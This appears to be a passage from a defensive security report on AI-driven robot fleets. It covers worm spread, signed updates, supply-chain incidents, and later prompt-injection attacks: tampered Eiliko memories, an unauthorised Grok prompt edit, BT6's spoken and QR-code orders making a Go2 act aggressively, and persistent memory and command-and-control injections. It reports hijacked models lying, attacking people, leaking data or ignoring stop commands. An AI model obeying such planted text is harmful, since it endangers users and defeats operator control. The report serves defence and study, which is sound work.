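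The 500-robot figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that every robot can reach every other one. Bluetooth has a short range, so in a large building an infected robot would mostly spread the worm to its neighbours, and robots in the middle of an infected group would have no uninfected robots within range. The row of robots is the extreme case, in which the worm advances at a steady rate of one robot every two hours.

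Movement can undo that protection. Robots that roam the building mix more randomly, as the formula assumes, and a robot that travels to another site can carry the worm there. AHA! describes an attacker who takes over one robot and walks it towards others.

Mixed firmware protects some robots and also slows the worm's spread to the rest, because some of its attempts target machines it can't infect. In the table, 20 immune robots reduce the effective spread rate from 0.5 to 0.3.

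A robot that is switched off can't catch the worm or pass it on, so shutting down the whole fleet every night pauses the spread. But if the attacker has hidden a program in the start-up routine, the spread resumes in the morning. The model also leaves out cleaning. An engineer can wipe a robot, but if the flaw remains, a nearby robot can reinfect it.

### What the defences cost

Giving each machine a unique key removes the flaw that made UniPwn so dangerous, because someone who takes one robot apart learns only that robot's key. But the factory has to load a different key into every robot, and someone has to store all the keys and release each one only to people entitled to it. For the example fleet of 10,000 delivery robots, that means storing 10,000 keys and getting the right one to a technician quickly. UniBLEed shows that the service that releases the keys must be protected as carefully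 as the keys.

Physical confirmation means that a robot ignores all set-up messages until someone presses a button on it, and stops listening again a few minutes later. This would be a strong defence against a worm on wheeled delivery robots, because they can't press buttons. Humanoids have hands, so a switch that needs a metal key would be safer for them. The drawback is that someone has to walk to every robot. At two minutes a robot, changing the Wi-Fi password would take one person an hour and 40 minutes in the 50-robot warehouse, or 333 hours for all 10,000 robots. Strangers can press the button on a robot that works on a pavement, so it still needs its own cryptographic key.

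Turning the radios off after set-up, if the robot allows it, gives much the same protection without a new button. In IEEE Spectrum, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." With Bluetooth off, an operator may need a cable to reconnect a robot that has lost its Wi-Fi. Turning off the G1's radio link would also disable the handheld remote, which staff might want in an emergency.

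Makers may leave such interfaces on to make debugging easier. The robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and that they often shipped with remote login and low-level control for this reason. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a fleet that works in public should have these interfaces off by default, as mature products such as cars usually do.

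Putting all 50 robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network makes the office computers safer from them, but the robots can still attack each other. To limit this, the operator has to block direct messages between robots or split them into smaller groups. With five groups of ten, a worm that spreads only over Wi-Fi reaches ten robots. These measures add equipment to maintain, and robots that coordinate directly would have to send their messages through a server. They also don't block attacks over Bluetooth, which doesn't pass through the Wi-Fi network.

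Running mixed software versions is the weakest of these defences. In AHA!'s tests, the UniPwn flaw affected Go2 versions 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and G1 versions 1.30 to 1.4.4. Buying different Unitree models would not have helped much either, because they all use firmware derived from the same codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Running versions different enough to help would roughly double the testing, and keeping some robots on old software leaves known flaws unfixed. The company would do better to get each fix to every robot quickly, provided the robots can verify that an update is genuine. Unitree's robots could not do so reliably, because attackers could forge their update files, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026).

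## Protecting software and model updates

Getting a repair to every robot quickly is useful only if the robots can distinguish the maker's updates from forgeries. They also need some protection against the maker's mistakes, because a harmful update from the maker will pass every authenticity check.

### How a robot decides that an update is genuine

Suppose the delivery company releases version 42 of its robots' software. Each robot downloads the file and its signed manifest and makes four main checks:

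1. **Hash.** The robot computes a hash, a short number worked out from every byte of the file, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. Changing one byte of the file gives a different hash, and with a sound method nobody can construct another file that matches.
2. **Digital signature.** The maker signs the manifest with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so a thief who takes a robot apart learns nothing that helps with a forgery.
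3. **Version number.** The robot refuses anything older than what it already runs. Otherwise an attacker could send it version 37, which the maker really did sign, and then exploit a flaw that version 38 fixed.
4. **Expiry date.** The robot refuses a manifest that is out of date. Without this check, an attacker who controls the connection could keep showing the robot last month's manifest, and the robot would never learn that a repair exists.

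The checks depend on each other. A forger can compute a correct hash for a malicious file, so the hash gives little protection unless a signature covers it. The signature also needs to cover the version number and expiry date, and the expiry check needs a trustworthy clock.

Model weights can go through the same four checks, since the update system handles them as a large file. The robot should check the signature before it opens the file, because some model formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Settings and system prompts should be signed too. Because they are small and change often, developers may treat them as ordinary messages and send them without signatures.

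### Unitree's update files

Unitree protected its robots' update files with encryption instead of a signature, a flaw that Andreas Makris found and that is recorded as CVE-2026-1442. The same key encrypted and decrypted the files. Because the robots had to decrypt their updates, the update software contained the secret material for making the key. Anyone who extracted it could decrypt a genuine update, alter it and encrypt it again. The robot would accept the altered update because it treated any correctly encrypted file as Unitree's own.

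According to GCVE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), the flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling as of 26 February 2026. The record rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The score would be higher if an attack did not require local access and some action by a user.

According to the AHA! advisory behind NVD's entry, there was no publicly documented way, when it was published, to insert a forged file without the owner's knowledge. The flaw alone therefore did not let a stranger re-task other people's robots. But the advisory warns that an attacker who also found a way into the update process could update robots in the field at will. A forged update could overwrite the robot's whole operating system and leave a backdoor that resists later updates.

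AHA! suggests signatures as a remedy. Unitree would keep a private key at the company and put only the public key in its robots. One drawback is that owners could no longer install their own software, which some research laboratories want to do. To allow this, a maker could let owners add their own key after pressing a button on the robot.

### Dividing the power to sign

With signatures, the maker has to protect the secret key, which the robots no longer hold. If one key can approve any update, whoever steals it can update the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that aims to limit the harm from a stolen key. It divides the work among roles with separate keys, and TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four roles that every system must have.

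| Role | What it signs | Where the key can be | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | Replace all the other keys and take over |
| Targets | The names and hashes of genuine update files | Offline | Very little without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | Offline or on the server | Very little without the timestamp key |
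| Timestamp | A short-lived note of which snapshot is the latest | On the server | Hide new updates until the other files expire |

A robot starts from the root file, then reads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order before downloading the update. *tuf client spec* requires the process to end with an error if any signature or hash is wrong. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining parts of different releases, such as new driving software with old model weights it was never tested with.

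The timestamp needs a new signature every day or so, so *Secure Update Framework Repository Key Management and Trust Delegation* (Cappos and Condra, 2010) allows the timestamp key to be online while the root key stays offline. A hijacker who captures the server might therefore get the timestamp key and could delay repairs, but could not make the robots install a malicious file.

The root keys only sign other keys, so the company seldom needs them. Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* suggests keeping them on a cheap netbook with its network connections disabled and carrying files to and from it on a USB stick. If a thief gets one of the keys they sign, the company uses the root keys to revoke it. The company can also replace a root key, but the current root key has to sign the new one, as *Offline Factory TUF Keys* explains for one commercial device platform.

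### What it takes to steal three keys out of five

TUF also lets a company require several signatures for one role. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. With a single key, the yearly risk of a forged approval is 5%. If five people each hold a key and any three must sign, a thief needs at least three keys, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

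The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three keys the thief gets, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four.

Requiring all five signatures would reduce the risk of theft further, but then one lost key would stop the company from releasing anything. The table assumes that each key also has a 5% yearly chance of being lost.

| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that a thief can sign | Yearly chance that lost keys block signing |
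|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The 0.12% holds only if the thefts are independent, which they often aren't. For example, all five keys might be in the same model of security device, with a 1% yearly chance that someone discovers a flaw that opens every one of them. Even if each key's overall risk stays at 5%, the chance of losing at least three rises to about 1.1%, roughly nine times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared device, so adding more keys of the same kind would hardly help, but using different devices, buildings and managers would.

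Stolen keys also accumulate. If thefts go unnoticed and the company never replaces its keys, each key has a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance that a thief ends up with at least three of the five is about 32%. Replacing all five every year keeps that ten-year risk near 1.2%.

### Uptane, the version for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, often from different suppliers, that need different software. Uptane adapts TUF to this with two separate repositories of signed information. The image repository lists every genuine file, with signatures from keys that the carmaker can keep offline. The director repository is online and selects the files that a particular car should install.

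The car gets the current time from a trusted source, then checks the signatures, versions and expiry dates from both repositories. It installs a file only if the director's description matches the one in the image repository. Someone who hijacks the director can therefore choose among genuine files but can't add a malicious one. They could still do some damage, for instance by sending mutually incompatible software to two parts of the car.

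In an example from Uptane, a supplier finishes new software for a brake module, signs it and hands it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to the image repository with a note of any conflicts with other modules. Uptane uses the term delegation for this arrangement, in which the carmaker lets another party sign certain files. The carmaker can limit the supplier's key to the brake module, so someone who steals that key can't sign software for the steering.

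The delivery company could use the same arrangement for its AI models. The machine-learning team would sign weights, the firmware team would sign firmware, and the robots would reject weights signed by the firmware team. The company would have to maintain a second repository and look after more keys, which seems worthwhile for 10,000 machines on public pavements.

### When the maker signs something malicious

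All these designs establish who approved a file, but not that the file is harmless. An attacker who gets into the process before the file is signed can obtain a valid signature.

The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, planted a program on the computer that built Orion. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for an altered version, then restored the original afterwards, so an engineer who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered software and released it to customers between March and June 2020.

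Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, but the attackers used the backdoor against only a small share of them. In early 2021, the White House put that share at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, when the security firm FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion.

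In July 2025, a similar attack hit Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to a popular code editor. Amazon's build system had an access token with broader permissions than it needed. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in an official version. The added code contained a written instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations.

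Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and that customers' systems were unharmed. That was luck, because the release process hadn't caught the change. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and published a clean version. The incident is closer to fleet hijacking than SolarWinds was, because the intruder didn't need to write a conventional backdoor when a few sentences in an official release would have been enough to give an AI agent a new task.

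Requiring three signers would not have helped in either case if all three had signed the same finished file without checking where it came from. The requirement helps much more if each signer's computer independently builds the software from the reviewed source code and compares hashes, because an attacker would then have to compromise several build systems in the same way. This protects against tampering like that at SolarWinds. At Amazon, the change was in the source code itself, so every build would have included it. The missing safeguard there was a second person's review of each change before release.

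Separate builds are harder to arrange for model weights. Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different numbers, so the hashes won't match, and a second training run may cost as much as the first. A company can still sign its training data and code and record which computers it used. But a signature on the weights can't rule out poisoned training data, so somebody also has to test the model's behaviour.

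### How fast a faulty update spreads

An update can also do great harm without an attacker. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects cyberattacks, sent a small configuration file to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file made the software look for a 21st input when there were only 20, and Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. At that average rate of roughly 109,000 a minute, the whole example fleet would crash in about five and a half seconds.

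The file came from CrowdStrike, so no authenticity check could have stopped it. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but these configuration files went to everyone at once. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that kept crashing before they could download the correction. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. About 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July, six days after the file was released.

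Staged release limits such damage by sending an update to a few machines and waiting before sending it to more. The waiting matters more than the gradual increase. The doubling schedule described earlier reaches all 10,000 robots in 44 minutes. If the delivery company took as long as CrowdStrike to react, the last robot would receive the faulty update 34 minutes before the company withdrew it.

A slower schedule might update 10 robots on Monday morning, another 100 on Tuesday, 1,000 on Wednesday and the remaining 8,890 on Thursday. The table compares the schedules, assuming someone stops the release 78 minutes after the fault first appears.

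| When the fault appears | All at once, in 10 minutes | Doubling, in 44 minutes | One group a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10,000 robots | 10,000 | 10 |
| After 36 hours of running | 10,000 | 10,000 | 110 |
| After two weeks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row shows why staged release is a weak defence against a patient attacker. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for two weeks, which is longer than the whole release schedule.

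Small groups can also miss rare faults. If an update breaks one robot in 100, there is a 90% chance that the first 10 robots all work (0.99¹⁰) and a 33% chance that the first 110 do. The fault is almost certain to have appeared by the time 1,110 robots have the update. The first groups should include every hardware version and several cities, since ten identical robots on the same dry street are a poor test. For new model weights, someone should also compare the updated robots' driving with that of the rest, because a robot may drive worse without reporting an error.

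Under the daily schedule, 89% of the fleet waits three days for a security repair. During that time, an attacker who obtains one of the updated robots can study the repair to find the flaw that the waiting robots still have. The company therefore needs a faster route for urgent repairs. A hijacker would prefer that route too, so it makes sense to require more signatures for it, say four of five instead of three.

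The robots can enforce the schedule themselves. If the signed manifest includes a release date, a robot in the Thursday group can refuse any update less than three days old unless the update has the extra signature for an urgent repair. This prevents someone who captures the update server from speeding up a release. Some tools for installing software packages already have a similar setting to ignore releases younger than a chosen age.

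### Planning to replace the signature method

The calculations above assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key. News emerged in early December 2026 that some of the mathematics behind today's cryptography is weaker than people had thought.

On 2 December, three US agencies announced in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit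 it.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) followed with a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods, and they say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

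None of these statements names an algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects outsiders' guesses and warns that they may or may not rest on inside information. This evidence does not show that update signatures are broken, but a fleet operator can reasonably conclude that a signature method may fail sooner than planned, with little public warning.

This matters more for robots than for websites. A website's owner can change its cryptography on the server, but a robot's bootloader may check signatures with a method and a public key that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. If the company buys robots in 2026 to run for ten years and the method fails in 2030, forgers have six years to exploit the failure. In a press release urging a faster transition, the US National Security Agency warned that firmware signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after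 purchase, and that owners may have to replace hardware (NSA, 2026). If replacing a part took an hour per robot, the example fleet would need 10,000 hours of work.

A robot with a replaceable signature method can avoid this, provided the company acts in time. The change goes roughly as follows:

1. The company sends software that can check the new method, and signs it with the old one.
2. It sends a new list of trusted keys, with signatures from both the old and the new root keys.
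3. For a while, the robots require both kinds of signature on every update.
4. The robots stop accepting the old method on its own.

The company has to complete the first two steps while the old method is still secure. Once attackers can forge old signatures, they can also sign a changeover to their own keys, and the robots will be unable to distinguish it from the genuine one. The last step is just as important, because as long as the robots accept either method, an attacker can use the weaker one.

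Requiring both signatures also protects the fleet if the new method turns out to be the weak one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described how an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but the case supports Otto's view in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that readiness depends on being able to change methods rather than on trusting any one of them.

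The robots need spare capacity for this. A signature under ML-DSA-65, one version of a US post-quantum standard, is about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. That adds almost nothing to a 5-gigabyte model, but it may not fit in the space a basic bootloader sets aside. The NSA therefore advises buyers to make sure that equipment has enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. A buyer can ask for this capacity in the contract at little cost, but adding it to 10,000 finished robots may be impossible.

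Soghoian worries that a rushed migration could itself take important systems down. For a robot fleet, that is a good reason to start early and release the change in stages. A mistake in the signature check could stop a robot from accepting any further update, including the fix, and someone would then have to repair it by hand.

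## Guarding instructions and memory stored as text

The behavior of a robot that runs on a language model depends on both the model's weights, which stay the same from one job to the next, and the text the model reads. Someone who changes that text can re-task the robot, and it will still pass every check on its firmware and weights, including signature checks.

Suppose that each of the 10,000 delivery robots uses a language model to decide what to do when it reaches an address. Before each decision, the robot's software joins several pieces of text together:

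- the system prompt, which the company writes and every robot shares
- the robot's memories, such as a note that one customer's ramp is steep
- the order, with any message from the customer
- a description of what the camera and microphone pick up, including signs and speech

The model reads all of this as one sequence, with no fixed boundary between commands and data. A conventional program keeps the two apart, so a customer's message can't give it new instructions unless the program has a flaw. Makers train models to give the system prompt priority over a stranger's message, but this only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in that message.

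An attacker can edit the system prompt or the memories where the company stores them, usually on a server. This requires some form of access, but it can affect the whole fleet at once. An attacker can also leave hostile text where a robot will read it, hoping that the model treats it as an instruction. This method, called prompt injection, requires no access, but it usually affects only the robots that read the text.

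### Energize Lab's companion robots

Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small talking robot for children and adults. Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who found the DJI flaw, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by The Verge. Energize Lab also kept profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 children.

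Azdoufal could change the robots' text as well as read it. He demonstrated this on a reporter's Eiliko by remotely altering its memory and the way its language model responded. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names the reporter as Sean Hollister, the journalist who had lain down in front of the Yarbo mower. The altered robot called Hollister "Martha", told him that his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. When he objected that a teacher had said otherwise, it told him to believe the robot instead.

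Some safeguards still worked. The robot warned Hollister not to get into a stranger's car, and when he asked whether vaccines cause autism, it replied that it was still learning about the topic. The vaccine reply was a weak safeguard because it avoided a false answer without giving the true one. In a later test, after Hollister reconnected the robot to the internet, it gave him sexually explicit and coercive commands. The safeguards blocked particular answers but didn't stop someone who could keep changing the text.

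Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. He had shown that he could read conversations from across the fleet, but the reported changes were all to one robot, and nobody has shown that the server would have accepted 68,000 edits. Control of the other robots' replies is therefore an inference, though it seems a reasonable one if the server checked permission to edit as poorly as it checked permission to read.

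The profiles would make such an attack worse. One of them described a customer as feeling isolated and finding it hard to trust family members. An attacker who can read the profiles and write to the robots' memories could give each robot different lies, fitted to its owner. Comparing the robots might then reveal little, because no two would have the same false memory.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

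Someone inside a company may be able to edit the stored instructions without exploiting a security flaw. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions.

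xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and whoever made this one got around it. The company did not say who that was, as Neowin's *criticism leads xai to open source grok system prompts* points out. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how the person had such extensive access, or why the change went unnoticed at first. Users spotted the strange answers, and xAI resolved the problem within a few hours.

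This is xAI's own account, and the company has an interest in blaming one unauthorised person. It was also the second such explanation in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. But even on xAI's account, one edit to a shared text changed the answers that users across the network received, without any retraining.

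xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The enforced review is the most useful of these. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official prompt, but someone who secretly edits the live prompt will not publish the edit. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the published text is the one in use.

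The operator of a robot fleet also couldn't rely on users to notice an edited prompt. Grok's answers were public and obviously off the subject, but if an edit made delivery robots leave one parcel in 200 at the wrong door, each affected customer would see one ordinary mistake.

### Hostile text in the robot's surroundings

At the 2026 Black Hat conference, the security team BT6 gave a Unitree Go2 robot dog new orders through its standard camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team did not break into the controller, steal a credential or change the firmware. The dog ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google's AI model for robots. In one experiment, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's input text, and the dog could then choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, a QR code contained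 an instruction to run at a person and jump.

BT6 sorted the failures into three kinds. In the first, a stranger's instruction makes the robot move against its task or safety rules. In the second, the robot takes its orders from the attacker instead of the operator. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it read earlier, so a command to stop a hijacked robot may not work if it passes through the language model.

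These demonstrations used one type of robot, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed on a street. They also show that a camera can let instructions into a robot that can read, since any wall, parcel or T-shirt in view can carry text from a stranger.

### Seven stages of a prompt attack

One hostile sentence need not be the whole attack. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into something closer to malicious software, which they call promptware. A kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, and the point of listing them is that a defender can interrupt any one. Elad Feldman joined as a fourth author for the February version. In the delivery fleet, the seven stages might look like this:

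1. **Initial access.** Hostile text reaches the model, perhaps in a customer's message.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to set aside its rules, which people often call jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The model looks through its own context for the files, tools and other machines it can reach.
4. **Persistence.** The text ends up somewhere the model will read it again.
5. **Command and control.** The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
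6. **Lateral movement.** The text reaches other robots, agents or users.
7. **Actions on objective.** The robot does what the attacker wanted, such as opening its lid for a thief.

An attack can succeed without going through all seven stages. Reconnaissance is unnecessary if the attacker already knows the system, and an attack that makes a robot do harm immediately needs neither persistence nor command and control. Blocking one of these stages therefore doesn't always stop the attack.

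The paper reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 of them pass through four or more stages according to its abstract, but its tally by period adds up to 22 (0 of 3 in 2023, 7 of 12 in 2024, and 15 of 21 since then). No attack went through more than five stages.

The increase since 2023 shows that longer attacks have become possible against real products. It doesn't measure how common they are, because the cases were chosen for their prominence and most were researchers' demonstrations.

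### How hostile text persists

Unless the text persists, an attacker has to present it to the robot again for every new task. Nassi and colleagues distinguish two ways to avoid this.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the hostile text is stored in a document, email or calendar entry and has no effect until the system looks that item up. In a 2025 demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices. A hostile line in a delivery robot's notes for one address would work the same way. It would have no effect until a robot got a parcel for that address, so a test elsewhere in the city would not find it.

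Injected text has a stronger hold when it doesn't depend on retrieval. This happens when it enters the agent's long-term memory, which the software loads into every session whatever the subject. Researchers demonstrated this against ChatGPT's memory feature in September 2024. Having ChatGPT browse a web page was enough to plant an instruction that made it send the attacker data from later conversations.

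Persistence appeared in none of the three cases from 2023 but in 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. One likely reason is that makers have been adding memory to their products because customers find it useful.

Shared memory is the main danger for a fleet. A hostile note affects only one robot if each robot keeps its own notes, but it can reach 10,000 robots if the company pools the notes so that all of them learn about a blocked path from the first one to meet it. Hostile text can also make AI systems spread it. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that made AI email assistants include the hostile text in messages they sent to other people's assistants.

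### Remote control through text

The content of a hostile memory is normally fixed, so the attacker has to decide in advance what the machine should do. With command and control, the attacker instead plants an instruction for the model to check a web page regularly and follow whatever it finds there, and can then change the machine's task by editing the page.

This requires somewhere to store the standing instruction and a model that can fetch outside text. Attackers did it through text alone in only two of the 36 cases. In October 2024, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly collect new commands from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In January 2026, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot made it request new instructions from the attacker's server, but only until the session ended. In some other cases, the attackers used prompt injection to run a program on the computer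 and then controlled that program in the usual way.

With only two examples, it is hard to say how reliable the method would be against a fleet. An operator can block it fairly easily by letting the robots' models fetch text only from a short list of addresses. Large public sites such as GitHub are risky to include, because attackers can post there. The operator also needs to keep the list up to date. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agents, researchers found that an approved web address had expired, bought it for $5 and used it to extract customer data.

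### Which controls work against which attack

In an essay also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue that discussion of these attacks has focused too narrowly on injection. They recommend a defence that "assumes initial access will occur" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain*, 2026) and concentrates on disrupting the later stages. The table applies that idea to the delivery fleet and lists the two kinds of server edit separately.

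| Control | Edited system prompt | Edited memory | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and versioned prompts | Robots reject it | No effect | No effect |
| Review of changes | Catches it, if nobody can bypass the review | Impractical for thousands of memories a day | No effect |
| Record of each memory's source | No effect | Exposes entries without a valid source | Limits what a stranger's text can influence later |
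| Expiry of memories | No effect | Shortens the harm | Shortens the harm |
| Filter for hostile text | Little effect | Little effect, unless it also checks memories | Catches many known attacks |
| Narrow tool permissions | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Approval for physical actions | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

These controls all depend on the server's permissions. Someone who can rewrite the list of approved tools or switch off the expiry dates can defeat that control.

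### Signing and reviewing the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest text to protect because it is short, rarely changes and is the same for every robot. The company can sign each version and the robots can check the signature and version number, just as they do with updates. If the model runs in the cloud, the program that sends it text has to check them instead, and the company should run that program separately from the database that holds the prompts.

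Keeping every version also lets an engineer see exactly which words changed and restore the previous text within minutes.

As with software, a second person should read each change before anyone signs it, and the signing process has to require that review. If a senior engineer can edit the live prompt directly "in an emergency", the review can be bypassed, as it was at xAI.

Reading the prompt is not enough either, because a reviewer can easily miss the word "not" being deleted from a safety rule in a prompt of 2,000 words, and a harmless-looking sentence can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. The company could run the old and new prompts on the same 500 recorded situations and have the reviewer check every case in which the robot's decision changes. This will catch broad changes, but it will probably miss one that applies only at a particular address, unless one of the 500 situations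 happened there.

### Recording where memories came from and when they end

Memories are harder to protect than instructions, because robots write them all day and no person can approve each one. A robot could sign its own memories, which would expose later edits on the server as long as the server didn't hold the robot's key. But a robot that saves hostile text as a memory will sign that memory too.

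The company therefore needs a record of where each memory came from, and limits on what each source may influence. A measurement from the robot's own wheels can make it slow down on a ramp. A customer's message can affect only that customer's deliveries. Text from a sign or a passer-by should be deleted at the end of the trip. No memory from these sources should be able to change the robot's rules, which should appear only in the signed prompt.

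The software around the model has to apply these rules by deciding which memories to load. If the software only labels a sentence "from a stranger" and loads it anyway, the model may ignore the label.

Expiry limits how many hostile memories build up. Suppose hostile text gets into the memory of two more robots every day and nobody notices. Without expiry, 730 robots have a hostile memory after a year. The general rule is

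affected robots = new cases per day × days until expiry,

so with a 30-day limit the number never exceeds 60, and with a seven-day limit it never exceeds 14. The price is that the robots also forget useful things, and every robot that visits the steep ramp only once a month has to learn about it again.

Summaries can defeat both source labels and expiry dates. Many agents save space by condensing old memories into new ones. If the summary is recorded as the robot's own work and given today's date, a stranger's sentence in it will be trusted more and kept longer than the original would have been. A summary should keep the least trusted source and the earliest expiry date of anything that went into it.

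Asking a person to confirm each new long-term memory is safer, and it suits a personal assistant that saves a few a week. But if 10,000 robots each saved five a day, staff would have to review 50,000 memories each day. Finding and clearing altered memories after an attack is a separate job, even with good records.

### Why a filter can't be the only barrier

A filter examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It is cheap to add and doesn't interfere with ordinary work, so an operator should probably have one. But attacks have no clear property that a filter can detect. A message saying that the customer has moved next door may be true, or it may come from a thief. The filter may be unable to distinguish the two because it examines only the wording, which can be identical in both cases.

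Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile texts and each attempt is independent. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

In November 2024, people competed to persuade Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over its money. The 482nd attempt succeeded and won about $47,000. An attacker can learn from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Someone who buys or steals a robot may be able to practise on it in private. If the text that works can enter a shared memory, a single success can affect the other machines that use that memory.

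A stricter filter raises more false alarms. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 reads 50 pieces of outside text a day, the fleet reads 500,000. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 would raise 500 false alarms a day. If ten of the texts were real attacks, about 98% of the alarms would be false, and staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms.

Attackers also change their methods, and instructions can arrive as speech or inside a picture. A filter that checks customers' messages will miss instructions written on a sign on a gate. For this reason, Nassi and colleagues class filters as a partial defence that needs a lot of maintenance. They found that every method strong enough to prevent an attack outright made systems noticeably less useful.

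A stronger approach is to have the robot settle its plan before it reads anything from a stranger. The model reads the signed prompt and the order, then plans to drive to 12 Elm Street, wait for the customer's code, open the lid and return. The software then holds the robot to that sequence. A hostile sign can't add a trip across town, though it may still affect details such as exactly where the robot stops. But the robot copes less well with real surprises, such as a customer waiting at the corner.

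### Limiting what the model can make the robot do

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that drives the robot to a point or opens its lid. With narrow permissions, a separate program gives the model only the tools it needs for the current step. While the robot is driving, for example, the model can't open the lid. The program follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret the text, so nothing written there can cause it to make an exception.

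Antipov reports that BT6 found two functions in the Go2's firmware, a skill named for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A delivery model needs neither, so the company should remove such functions or block them outside the model. An instruction in the system prompt not to use them is also text, which an attacker could override.

Permissions can't prevent misuse of a tool that the job requires. A delivery robot has to be able to open its lid, which is also what a thief wants it to do. The company can require approval before the lid opens, but asking a person every time would be expensive. If each robot made 20 deliveries a day and each approval took ten seconds, the fleet would need about 556 hours of approvals daily, or roughly 70 people on eight-hour shifts.

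A fixed rule can handle the ordinary cases. The lid opens if the robot is within a few metres of the address in the signed order and the customer has entered the right code. If one delivery in 1,000 falls outside the rule, staff have 200 requests a day to review, which take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. They have time to spend longer on each request, and they should, because people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop checking them.

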